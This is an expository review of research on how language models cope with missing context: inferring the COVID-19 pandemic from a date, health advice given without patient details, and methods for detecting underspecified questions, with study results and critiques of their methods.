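
The last two columns are for prompts that referred to COVID-19.

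The date, the background and whether the pandemic was real made almost no difference to the first three models' accuracy. Qwen scored 0.771 when the prompt described an invented pandemic in 2079, the same as its best score with the true date and COVID-19. The models had usually picked up the dates in the prompts. When the prompt gave 8 August 2020, all four repeated it in every reply. When it gave 2008, DeepSeek answered 2020 in up to 7.5% of replies.

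The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its accuracy varied more and tended to be lower with the invented pandemic and the 2008 date, though the whole range was only 1.3 percentage points. Without a date or background, it misdated the survey by almost five years on average and sometimes named an election as the major event. Adding the right date to the COVID-19 prompts without background lowered its accuracy from 0.748 to 0.740.

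Zhang and Ma conclude that the models recognized the information about time but gave it little weight. Another possibility is that the information added little. The profiles already contained the person's views on matters such as social distancing, and the questions were about "current events regarding COVID-19". A model given the fact that someone strongly supports distancing can predict many of their other answers without being given the month.

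For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether a model can infer a pandemic that the prompt doesn't mention. The three models that named COVID-19 in every undated reply had the name in their prompts. The experiment tests whether extra context changes a model's answers, but the grandmother question requires the model to supply the context itself.

When prompts called an invented pandemic BEIGUO, Qwen still named COVID-19 as the major event in 59% of replies without a date or background. Adding the date 8 August 2020 raised that to 99.9%. The date also raised DeepSeek's share from 4% to 22% and gpt-oss-120b's from 3% to 15%, while Gemma kept the invented name in all but one reply either way. So a date alone can lead some models to name COVID-19, at least when the rest of the prompt describes life in a pandemic.

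Zhang and Ma ran DeepSeek on all 16 surveys, and accuracy again moved by about one point at most within each survey. The date did not always bring up the pandemic. When the prompt gave only the date 6 June 2020 and asked for one major event, the model named the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in all 1,151 replies and mentioned COVID-19 in three. For the survey of 7 November, it named the presidential election in all 860 replies and mentioned COVID-19 in two. These are reasonable answers to a request for one event, but the pandemic still affected whether to visit a grandmother on both days, and a model that considered only the main news event would miss that.

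### Common sense from before the pandemic

Some people were still affected by the pandemic after its rules ended. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, cite an estimate that more than 400 million people worldwide have Long COVID, a lasting illness after an infection. They examined whether three tests of "common sense" (CommonsenseQA, Social IQA and Physical IQA) rest on the assumption that people do not have Long COVID, autism or impaired vision. Researchers built all three tests before Long COVID became widespread.

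One CommonsenseQA question asks what a light breakfast before work would avoid. The official answer is "full stomach", but indigestion may be a more likely answer for someone whose Long COVID affects digestion. The annotators with Long COVID rejected the official answer, as did one of the three without it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rejected it only when the researchers told it that the person had Long COVID.

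Despite this example, the full results do not show that telling a model about the person's condition is enough. Halevy and colleagues took 300 questions from each test, told three models that the person had Long COVID, and added "none of the above" to the choices. They then checked whether the models abandoned the official answer on the questions that annotators with the condition had flagged. They used balanced accuracy, which averages performance on flagged and unflagged questions, so guessing scores about 0.5. GPT-4o mini scored 0.50 to 0.58, Llama 3.3 70B 0.45 to 0.55, and GPT-5 0.41 to 0.50.

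The standard for a right answer was uncertain. All five annotators helped write the study, and only two had Long COVID. At least one of those two flagged 6% to 10% of the questions in each test, but both flagged the same question less than 2% of the time. Low scores may partly reflect disagreement about which answers the condition changes. The breakfast example still shows how a model can score well on a pre-pandemic answer key by assuming that nothing has changed.

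### Tests of assistants during the pandemic

During the pandemic, researchers tested assistants mostly with questions that named it. For *Voice Assistants' Responses to Questions About the COVID-19 Vaccine* (Sossenheimer, Hong and colleagues, 2023), 466 Americans asked Siri, Google Assistant or Alexa two questions in April 2021. About 90% received a direct answer to "Is the COVID vaccine safe?", and it was nearly always encouraging. When they asked "Should I get the COVID vaccine?", 93% received a list of websites. The answer to the second question depends more on who is asking, but neither question required the assistant to work out that there was a pandemic.

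*Evaluating Voice Assistants' Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination in Portuguese* also asked about the vaccine by name. A later test of chatbots, *Proficiency, Clarity, and Objectivity of Large Language Models Versus Specialists' Knowledge*, asked about COVID-19 in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot each got 32 of 33 items right, so by then the leading chatbots could answer many questions about the disease correctly when the question named it.

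For *A Qualitative Evaluation of Language Models on Automatic Question-Answering for COVID-19* (June 2020), Oniani and Wang retrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 9,000 scientific articles about coronaviruses and asked it 12 questions from a public research challenge. Where a question did not mention COVID-19, they added the name at the end. This was sensible for a test of medical knowledge, but it meant the model never had to infer that a question was about COVID-19. The chatbots that health agencies built for the pandemic also had this context in advance. A person who opened Clara, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's bot described in *Chatbots in the fight against the COVID-19 pandemic*, had already shown what the question was about.

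*Alexa, Am I Pregnant?* (Schindler-Ruwisch and Esposito, 2021) is the closest study to everyday use. In late May 2020, the researchers asked Alexa 40 common questions about pregnancy and compared its replies with professional guidance. Alexa answered only four accurately, gave 21 answers that weren't based on evidence, and could not answer 14. Because Alexa did so badly overall, and the researchers had no comparable results from before the pandemic, the study can't show whether Alexa overlooked the pandemic in particular.

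### What a controlled test would need

No known published test compares everyday questions with versions that differ only in leaving out the pandemic. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a model's verb tenses using events in place of years, but their cue for 2020 was "During the initial COVID-19 lockdowns". One benchmark includes a research query with the words "during the COVID-19 pandemic" deleted, but the original query was about the pandemic.

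A proper test would include questions that never mention the pandemic but whose right answers it changed, such as "I woke up with a cough. Should I go to work?" It would also include questions the pandemic did not affect, such as how long to boil an egg, to catch models that bring up COVID-19 regardless of the question. Each question would keep the same wording while the date changed, for example from Saturday 13 April 2019 to Saturday 11 April 2020 and then Saturday 11 April 2026. Matching the season and the day of the week would rule them out as reasons for a different answer.

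Researchers would then add information in steps to find out why a model fails.

| What the model receives | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| The question alone | The default assumption does not fit the asker's situation |
| The question, date and country | The model did not infer the pandemic, or does not know the rules |
| The same, plus a statement that there is a pandemic | The model does not know the rules, or did not apply them |
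| The same, plus that week's official rules | The model did not use information in front of it |

The difference in accuracy between the second and third rows would measure how often models fail to infer the pandemic from the date. For the 2019 and 2026 dates, the third and fourth rows would include a statement that no pandemic restrictions applied.

The test would have to count misses (normal-times advice for a date in the pandemic) separately from false alarms (pandemic advice for a date outside it). A model that warned about COVID-19 in every answer would have no misses, and it might score well overall if most of the questions came from 2020.

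The right answers would have to come from the official advice for each place and date, including exceptions such as visits to provide care. Later knowledge could distort the results. The US government issued new guidance on face masks on 3 April 2020, so a model that recommended masks for a question dated 15 March might be giving good medical advice that officials had not yet given. Scoring would need to distinguish such hindsight from a mistake about the situation.

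Zahran and colleagues found that changing a date also changes some answers for no good reason. Researchers would therefore have to repeat each question and include several ordinary dates so they could subtract this background variation.

Testing today's models is also difficult because their training data runs well past 2020. A model told that today is 11 April 2020 might treat the date as false or part of a game, as Gemini 3 did with a true date in 2025. Researchers could instead present the question as a message sent on that day and ask what reply the sender needed. This would avoid disputes over the date but draw attention to it, so the model might do better than in ordinary use.

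Researchers could use an invented outbreak to test whether a model can handle an emergency missing from its training data. They could place fictional news reports and local rules in a searchable collection, give the model a date and a country, and ask the same question about the cough. Nothing in the question would hint that something had changed, so the model would have to look for current advice without being prompted.

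## Missing facts about the person asking

Suppose someone asks a model, "What should I take for a headache?" without giving any other details. The model might suggest ibuprofen, which is fine for most adults. But ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and it can harm the fetus in later pregnancy. Paracetamol is usually safer in both cases, though someone with liver disease may need a lower dose or a different drug. If the headache came on suddenly and is the worst of the person's life, they need emergency care.

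*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about painkillers to illustrate that better medical knowledge can't supply missing facts about the patient. A search can show which painkillers are safe in pregnancy, but not whether the person asking is pregnant. Some of these facts are in medical records, which a chatbot often can't see, and others are known only to the patient.

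People with liver disease ask about headaches in much the same words as everyone else, so the wording gives little sign of who has the disease. The usual headache advice is therefore right for most people who ask but can be dangerous for the rest.

### Asking for the hidden symptoms

Abbasian and colleagues tested how much asking questions helps a system. They took 1,034 cases from Synthea, a program that generates artificial patient records. Each had a diagnosis and, on average, about eight symptoms. They hid about half the symptoms at random and kept only cases where the remaining symptoms fitted several diagnoses.

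Five models then named the diagnosis under three conditions. In the first, they answered directly from the visible symptoms. In the second, they reworded and expanded the question before answering it. In the third, a separate program first asked a simulated patient up to five yes-or-no questions about other symptoms. The patient answered from the full record, and the model received the results. The table shows how often each model's first guess exactly matched the recorded diagnosis.

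| Model | Direct answer | After rephrasing | After clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 0.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.0% | 10.0% | 71.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 7.4% | 68.8% |

The last column counts as wrong the 35 cases in which the questioning program gave up.

Rephrasing did little because new wording can't supply a symptom that the patient left out. Information theory has a general rule for this. If S is the hidden symptom, Q the question and Q′ the rewording, then

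I(S; Q′) ≤ I(S; Q)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rephrasing can still help a model use what the question does contain, which may explain the small gains for Claude and Mistral.

The questioning program chose its questions with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, in this case between diagnoses and symptoms. It looked up the visible symptoms, retrieved up to eight diagnoses that fitted them and gave each the same weight. For every symptom it had not yet asked about, it then calculated how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty on average:

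gain = H − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For n equally likely diagnoses, it equals log₂ n.

In a constructed example, eight equally likely diagnoses remain, so H is 3 bits. Four of them cause a fever, so either answer to a question about fever leaves four diagnoses and lowers H to 2 bits, a gain of 1 bit. Only one causes a rash. A yes to a rash would settle the diagnosis, but the chance of a yes is only one in eight, and a no would leave seven diagnoses. Asking about a rash gains 0.54 bits on average, so the program asks about the fever. The program chose each question, and GPT-5.5 put it into plain language.

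If the answer was yes, the program discarded every diagnosis that the graph did not link to the symptom, and if it was no, it discarded every diagnosis that the graph did link to it. This is too strict for real medicine, since a patient can have flu without a fever. When only one diagnosis remained, the final model had little to do except confirm it, which helps explain why five quite different models had similar scores.

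### How much the hidden symptoms were worth

The rise from a few percent to more than 57% exaggerates the value of the hidden symptoms. The researchers required the exact diagnosis name in the record, so a model that answered "acute sinusitis" instead of "viral sinusitis" got no credit. Models received a list of candidate names only after the questioning. No condition gave them the list without the answers, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the symptoms from the effect of the list.

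Grouping diagnoses by their codes in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases, reduces the problem with names. By this measure, the first guess was right in 27.2% to 45.9% of cases without questioning and 78.8% to 80.6% with it. For broad categories of disease, the figures were 74.7% to 83.8% without questioning and 89.0% to 90.8% with it. The visible symptoms were therefore usually enough to identify the general kind of illness, and the hidden ones helped narrow it down. No independent clinician checked the codes and categories the researchers assigned.

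The mix of diagnoses was also very uneven. Viral sinusitis, acute viral pharyngitis (a sore throat) and acute bronchitis made up 67.8% of the cases. A program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have been right 29.0% of the time, more often than any of the models did without questioning. When several related diagnoses remained after questioning, the researchers told the final model to prefer viral to bacterial sinusitis unless it saw particular signs. That rule is medically reasonable, but it favours the most common answer in the test.

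A model's consistency did not show whether it had enough information. The researchers put one case of viral pharyngitis to the models 500 times. Without asking questions, several models answered "acute tonsillitis" every time.

Abbasian and colleagues also tested 487 questions about food, such as "Can I eat white rice with chicken curry?" from someone with type 2 diabetes. They removed the health condition, and the program asked six questions on average to recover it. The models then correctly judged whether the food was safe 86.4% to 91.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% to 89.5% when they answered directly.

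However, the prompts for direct and rephrased answers still included the health condition, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse models do without it. A system that started without the condition could still do slightly better than models that had it from the start, perhaps because the program also passed on evidence from clinical guidelines. The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 called 42 of the 186 unsafe foods safe when it answered directly and 6 after the questioning, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro made 5 such errors when it answered directly and 26 after the questioning.

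In both tasks, the simulated patient understood every question and answered correctly. Real patients may misunderstand a question, not know the answer or forget a medicine they take.

### What real people tell a model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models with real people in a randomized study. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

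Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK played the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

When the models received the whole scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned model was about as good at choosing what to do and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

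The conversations show that some of the loss occurred before the models gave advice and some afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, well below their results when given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those. But people also failed to pick out correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. Missing context explains part of the gap, but the study can't establish exactly how much.

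Some errors came from the models' default assumptions. In one conversation, a model gave a UK participant part of an American phone number and recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

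The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting patients to supply details they have left out. But these models already named a relevant condition almost every time they had all the details, so more medical knowledge alone would not have closed that gap. The participants had the details in front of them, whereas a real patient would have to decide which facts about their life were relevant, though they would know their symptoms better than someone playing a part.

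Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model in the role of the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario did not predict how well people did at the same task, and their success at choosing a course of action predicted people's only weakly. Real patients may therefore benefit less from clarifying questions than the error-free simulated patient in the study by Abbasian and colleagues.

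### Beliefs that a question reveals

A question often gives clues to what a person believes, even though it may not reveal their health. In *Pregnant Questions*, Srikanth, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) collected 500 questions about pregnancy and infant care from a health chatbot, Reddit and Google searches. One parent asked, "Is there a good non-dairy baby milk I can supplement for my newborn?" The question suggests that the parent mistakenly believes newborns can safely drink non-dairy milk. Recommending a brand would answer the question without correcting this dangerous belief.

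Health experts identified 2,727 beliefs that the questions assumed or suggested. Other experts judged 20% to 31% of these beliefs false or a matter of opinion, depending on the source of the questions. In a sample of 200 beliefs, the experts who answered the questions had addressed most of them without being told to, and they were more likely to address the false ones.

GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, failed to identify 63% of the beliefs in the sample. It did worse on beliefs that a question only suggested than on beliefs that the question presupposed. Giving the model the experts' list of beliefs raised the average completeness rating of its answers only from 4.43 to 4.45 out of 5. The list helped more when the asker very probably held a false belief. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

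The place where someone asks a question can also reveal their concern. One question was "Should I push grandparents for flu shot and tdap?" (Tdap is a vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough.) On its own, the question might be about whether the vaccines are safe for older people, but if a new mother asks it on a parenting forum, it is more likely about protecting the baby.

### Whom a default answer suits

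When a model doesn't know who is asking, its answer fits some people better than others. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues measured this for health and financial advice in *Safe for Whom?* (2025). They asked professionals to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions without information about the clients. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without the client's profile and once with it.

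Without a profile, the answers typically scored 5, or "safe". For clients with low vulnerability, they scored 5 or 6. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. For highly vulnerable clients, five facts raised the score from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The results were similar whether the researchers chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that ordinary users said they would mention. For health questions, the two lists of five shared 4.5 facts on average. People therefore seem to know what matters, but the incomplete messages in the study by Bean and colleagues suggest that they don't always mention it. Since no experts checked o3's ratings, the direction of the effect is more reliable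 than its size.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used a model to rate the safety of the health advice in 5,657 conversations from 427 of these people twice, first from the conversation alone and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations.

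About a quarter of the conversations that the model rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Only 5.6% to 9.9% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Ratings changed most for fitness advice. Depending on the country, 27.6% to 38.0% of those conversations were rated high-risk without the profile and 54.8% to 68.0% with it. Fasting or lifting heavy weights may be safe for a healthy adult but not for someone with an eating disorder or a recent operation.

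These are a model's estimates of risk, not records of harm, and a model given a list of someone's illnesses may be more likely to find danger. The participants were paid volunteers, and the conversations in this comparison were riskier than average even without a profile. ChatGPT may also not have had access to the earlier conversations when it answered. Still, the users had already revealed the relevant facts, so a system with memory could sometimes use them without asking again.

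Missing context also makes it hard to tell which model is better. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, examined 3,580 questions from five collections used to test models. Three models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. For each of these, the researchers used models to generate up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up could be "Do you have high blood pressure?", with "yes" as a possible answer. In a sample of the follow-up questions, human reviewers considered about 76% important.

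The researchers compared three pairs of models, with people and other models as judges. In the first setting nobody received the added context, in the second only the judges did, and in the third both the judges and the answering models did. The table shows how human judgements changed between no context and full context. Agreement is the average share of judges who sided with the majority, and the remaining preferences were ties.

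| Models compared | Agreement without context | Agreement with context | Preferred without context | Preferred with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 76.0% | 40% / 49% | 53% / 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 74.7% | 59% / 38% | 56% / 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.3% | 39% / 54% | 49% / 34% |

Context increased agreement for every pair of models, but among human judges the increase was statistically significant only for the pair Claude and Llama. Among model judges, agreement rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and every increase was significant. Three judges who chose between two answers by tossing coins would still score 75% on this measure, or somewhat less if they sometimes declared a tie.

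Two of the three human rankings reversed when context was added. Each ranking is based on at most 100 questions, so Gemini's 49% to 40% lead over GPT-4o without context could easily be chance. The model judges rated all 1,881 questions and provide stronger evidence that Gemini and GPT-4o switched places. They preferred Gemini by 53% to 39% without context and GPT-4o by 68% to 32% with it. They did not confirm the other reversal, since they preferred Gemma to Jamba in both settings. When the human judges had the context but the answering models did not, people still preferred Gemini to GPT-4o, which suggests that GPT-4o gained mainly by adapting its answers to the person.

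Malaviya and colleagues also examined whom GPT-4o's default answers suited. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people, such as children, young adults and the elderly. The ratings were higher for people from Western cultures, those with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. They were also higher for people with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts. The researchers describe this as a possible tilt towards users from "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies.

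The evidence for the tilt is limited. People rated the answers to only 75 questions, 25 each for age, culture and income. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The claim about richer users is therefore the weakest of the three. The test also covered only one model's default answers, and that model is now more than two years old.

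Even when the prompt told GPT-4o a characteristic of the person asking, Gemini rated the answers better for some values of that characteristic than for others. The differences were especially large for gender, age and how long or detailed an answer the person wanted.

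## Detecting that a question depends on missing information

A model can look up or ask for a missing fact only if something first shows that the fact is missing. Detecting the gap is easiest when software requires the fact. A weather service can't return a forecast without a location, so a simple program can check whether the location field is empty. A question like "Should I visit my grandmother this weekend?" has no required fields, so this check doesn't work for it.

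Models from 2024 often failed to notice even that a required detail was missing. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) took requests that a model could complete by calling tools, meaning outside programs, and deleted details that the tools required. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" The models had to say whether each of 599 such requests contained enough information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "no" or "I don't know" for 42% of them, GPT-4o for 18% and the smallest Llama 3 model for 2%. A model that overlooks a missing detail may fill the tool's input field with something useless. In one illustration, a user wants their name translated, and the model translates the words "my name". A program that checks only whether the field contains text would accept this.

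Identifying the missing fact is harder without fields. In *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) removed one fact from the background to each trivia question and had models ask for it. One question asks when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born, and the remaining text names the composer but gives no date of birth. GPT-4o's questions recovered only 48% as much of the missing information as questions written by one of the researchers. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because a fact was always missing.

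For questions without fields, researchers have mainly asked a model to label the question, compared its answers under different contexts, or measured how much its interpretations vary.

### Asking a model for a label

The simplest method labels a question "fully specified" or "underspecified". The SituatedQA classifiers did this for time and place.

*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) introduced DUST, a collection of 2,123 sentence pairs that served as an early test of whether general models could detect missing information. One pair is "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". The researchers wrote a statement that labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specified, then swapped the labels and checked which version a model assigned a higher probability. Mistral 7B, the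 best model, assigned a higher probability to the correct labels 74% of the time. GPT-2 did so 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A second experiment tested the models' interpretations without mentioning underspecification. A model should assign about equal probability to either man having the telescope after "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", and should strongly favour one of them after a clearer version. The models' preferences were not significantly stronger after the clearer versions, so the models had either settled on one reading of the unclear sentences or misread the clear ones. These models are now several generations old, but the experiments show that a model may label a sentence correctly when asked and still not use that knowledge when interpreting it.

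Huang and colleagues used a classifier to find underspecified questions in existing tests of question answering. They first tried ten open models on 855 labelled questions, about half of them underspecified. The best, a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, labelled 71% correctly, and 77% on a set of 150 questions checked by an expert in linguistics. They then ran it on 3,824 questions from four widely used datasets. It labelled as underspecified 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

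These shares are rough. If the classifier wrongly flagged 23% of complete questions in every dataset, it would have flagged at least 23% of TriviaQA, but it flagged less. Its error rate must therefore vary between datasets, so subtracting a single rate would not correct the shares. The shares also depend on what counts as missing information. When Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort their 3,580 questions, it classified 18% as missing essential information, although three models agreed that more than half needed further context.

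The label "underspecified" also doesn't show what is wrong with a question. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier called it underspecified because historians dispute how Franz Liszt's father died. Knowing more about the asker would not settle that. The classifier gave the same label to a question with a false premise, which treats "The Wedding March" and "Here Comes the Bride" as one piece of music, though Mendelssohn wrote the first and Wagner the second.

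To see how much the missing context mattered, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the flagged questions. Each model then answered the questions the other had rewritten. The table shows how closely the wording of the answers matched the expected answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, original → rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
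| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 38.8 → 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 41.2 → 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 76.0 → 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 37.1 → 46.5 |

The gains are an upper bound on what rewriting could achieve in practice, because the rewriting model saw the expected answer. If it knows that the answer is Manchester City, it can choose a competition, a year and a measure of wealth that lead to that club. A model answering a real user would have to guess those details or ask for them. The rewritten questions may also contain hints. Huang and colleagues found that the rewrites shared few words with the answers, but a rewrite can narrow down the possible answers without repeating any words from the correct one. The bound is not strict, since the classifier still flagged between 14% and 36% of the rewritten questions.

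Questions from real users show a similar effect. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. One person posted a picture from a video game and asked whether there were more baby dragons "besides those 3". GPT-5.1 rewrote the questions to include what the askers had left out, which in this example was the name of the game and the quest, and people checked the rewrites. The rewrites raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.5% to 56.7%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%.

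Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points from rewriting alone. A search for baby dragons is unlikely to help much without the name of the game they come from. However, much of the missing information was in the pictures, and rewriting put it into words, so part of the gain from rewriting, especially for small models, may come from making the pictures easier to interpret. The researchers had also discarded questions that older models answered well, so the scores make typical questions look harder than they are.

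### Answering under several contexts

A second method tests whether context changes the answer. It lists plausible contexts for a question, with an answer for each. A program or a model then groups the answers by meaning and flags the question if the groups differ in a way that matters. The result shows which fact the answer depends on, unlike a bare label.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this into a measurement. Their example is "Who is the president of this country?" One model writes clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and another answers the question several times with each clarification attached. The method then splits the uncertainty in the answers into two parts:

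H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | c)

Y is the answer and C is the context. H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty (in bits) used earlier to choose questions about symptoms. The first term on the right measures how much the answers depend on the context. The second measures the uncertainty that remains once the context is fixed, which mostly reflects what the model doesn't know.

Suppose someone asks, "I woke up with a cough. Should I go to work?" and there are two equally likely contexts, a pandemic and ordinary times. If the model always answers "no" in a pandemic and "yes" in ordinary times, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it comes from the context. Now suppose someone asks when a particular bridge opened, and the model gives each of two dates half the time whatever the context. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from the context, so asking the user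 about their situation would not help.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions that people had marked as ambiguous or not. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scored higher than a randomly chosen unambiguous one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | AmbigQA |
|---|---|
| Variation in answers to the original question | 0.549 |
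| Asking the model how confident it is that the question is ambiguous | 0.550 |
| Varying the context, with clarifications written by GPT-4 | 0.717 |
| Varying the context, with clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 |

The gap between the last two rows shows that listing the contexts is the weak step. When given the right clarifications, GPT-3.5, an old model, could often tell that the answer changed, but GPT-4 did not always produce those clarifications itself. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only after reading several Wikipedia pages. Newer models would probably write better lists, though no list is sure to be complete.

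The method also needs a rule for which differences matter. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, a study of questions about Indian mutual funds, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) count a missing fact as material if changing it moves the answer by more than a set tolerance. For example, investors can buy the HDFC Flexi Cap Fund in a "Direct" or a "Regular" version, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. Over the same three years, one returned 14.72% a year and the other 13.97%. On an investment of one million rupees, that is a difference of about 29,300 rupees, so someone who asks about the fund's returns needs to know which version the figure describes. The boiling time of an egg also depends on altitude, but for most cooks the difference is too small to justify a question.

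Two pieces of advice differ materially if they would lead the person to do different things, which a numerical tolerance can't capture. A system that ignores how likely each context is would flag missing information too often. For instance, "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it seldom does. A rare context may still matter, though, if the usual advice would be dangerous in it.

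### Measuring the spread of interpretations

The third method estimates how likely the different interpretations are. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, call their version Intent-Sim. It takes a request and returns a number:

1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. The same model plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A smaller model groups replies that mean the same thing.
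4. A program calculates the entropy of the groups. The higher the number, the more useful it should be to ask the real user.

Suppose that someone asks, "What do I need to show to fly to New York?" and the model's clarifying question is "Where are you flying from?" In this constructed case, six of the ten simulated users say Chicago, three say London and one says Paris. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits

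If all ten had said Chicago, it would be 0. An even split among three cities would give about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three groups.

A weakness of Intent-Sim is that it groups the users' replies, not the advice that follows from them. In the example, travellers from London and Paris usually need the same documents, so grouping by advice would give a split of six to four and an entropy of 0.97 bits. If every departure city led to the same advice, Intent-Sim would still give an entropy of 1.30 bits and lead to an unnecessary question.

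Zhang and Choi's Intent-Sim simulates the user's replies to a clarifying question in order to separate uncertainty about what the user means (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge (epistemic). An older method samples answers to the original question and measures how much they vary. But answers to "Who won the US Open?" can vary because the question doesn't specify the men's or the women's tournament, or because the model hasn't learned who won. The user can help only with the first problem. Simulated replies to "Which event?" depend much less on whether the model has learned the results. Intent-Sim measures only aleatoric uncertainty, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly once the user has replied.

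Zhang and Choi tested the method on question answering, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table applies the same measure as before to whether clarification would improve the model's answer.

| Task and model | Spread of answers | Intent-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, GPT-3 | 0.625 | 0.628 |
| Question answering, Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.501 |
| Question answering, Llama 2 13B | 0.552 | 0.570 |
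| Sentence judgements, Llama 2 7B | 0.467 | 0.531 |
| Sentence judgements, Llama 2 13B | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.531 | 0.512 |

Intent-Sim beat all three rival methods in four of the six cases, but most of its scores were only slightly better than guessing. When GPT-3 could ask for clarification on 30% of the questions in the question-answering test, choosing them with Intent-Sim captured 49% of the improvement from asking every time. Measuring the spread of answers also captured 49%. In a preprint, Zhang and Choi (2023) reported that their system doubled the gains from random selection when it could ask for clarification on 10% of inputs. In the 2025 results, it did so in only one of the six cases.

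The test also made clarification easier than it would be in practice. GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions and replies that the models received, and it could see the possible interpretations. Zhang and Choi add that the likely meanings of a request depend on time, place and personal preference, which their data did not cover.

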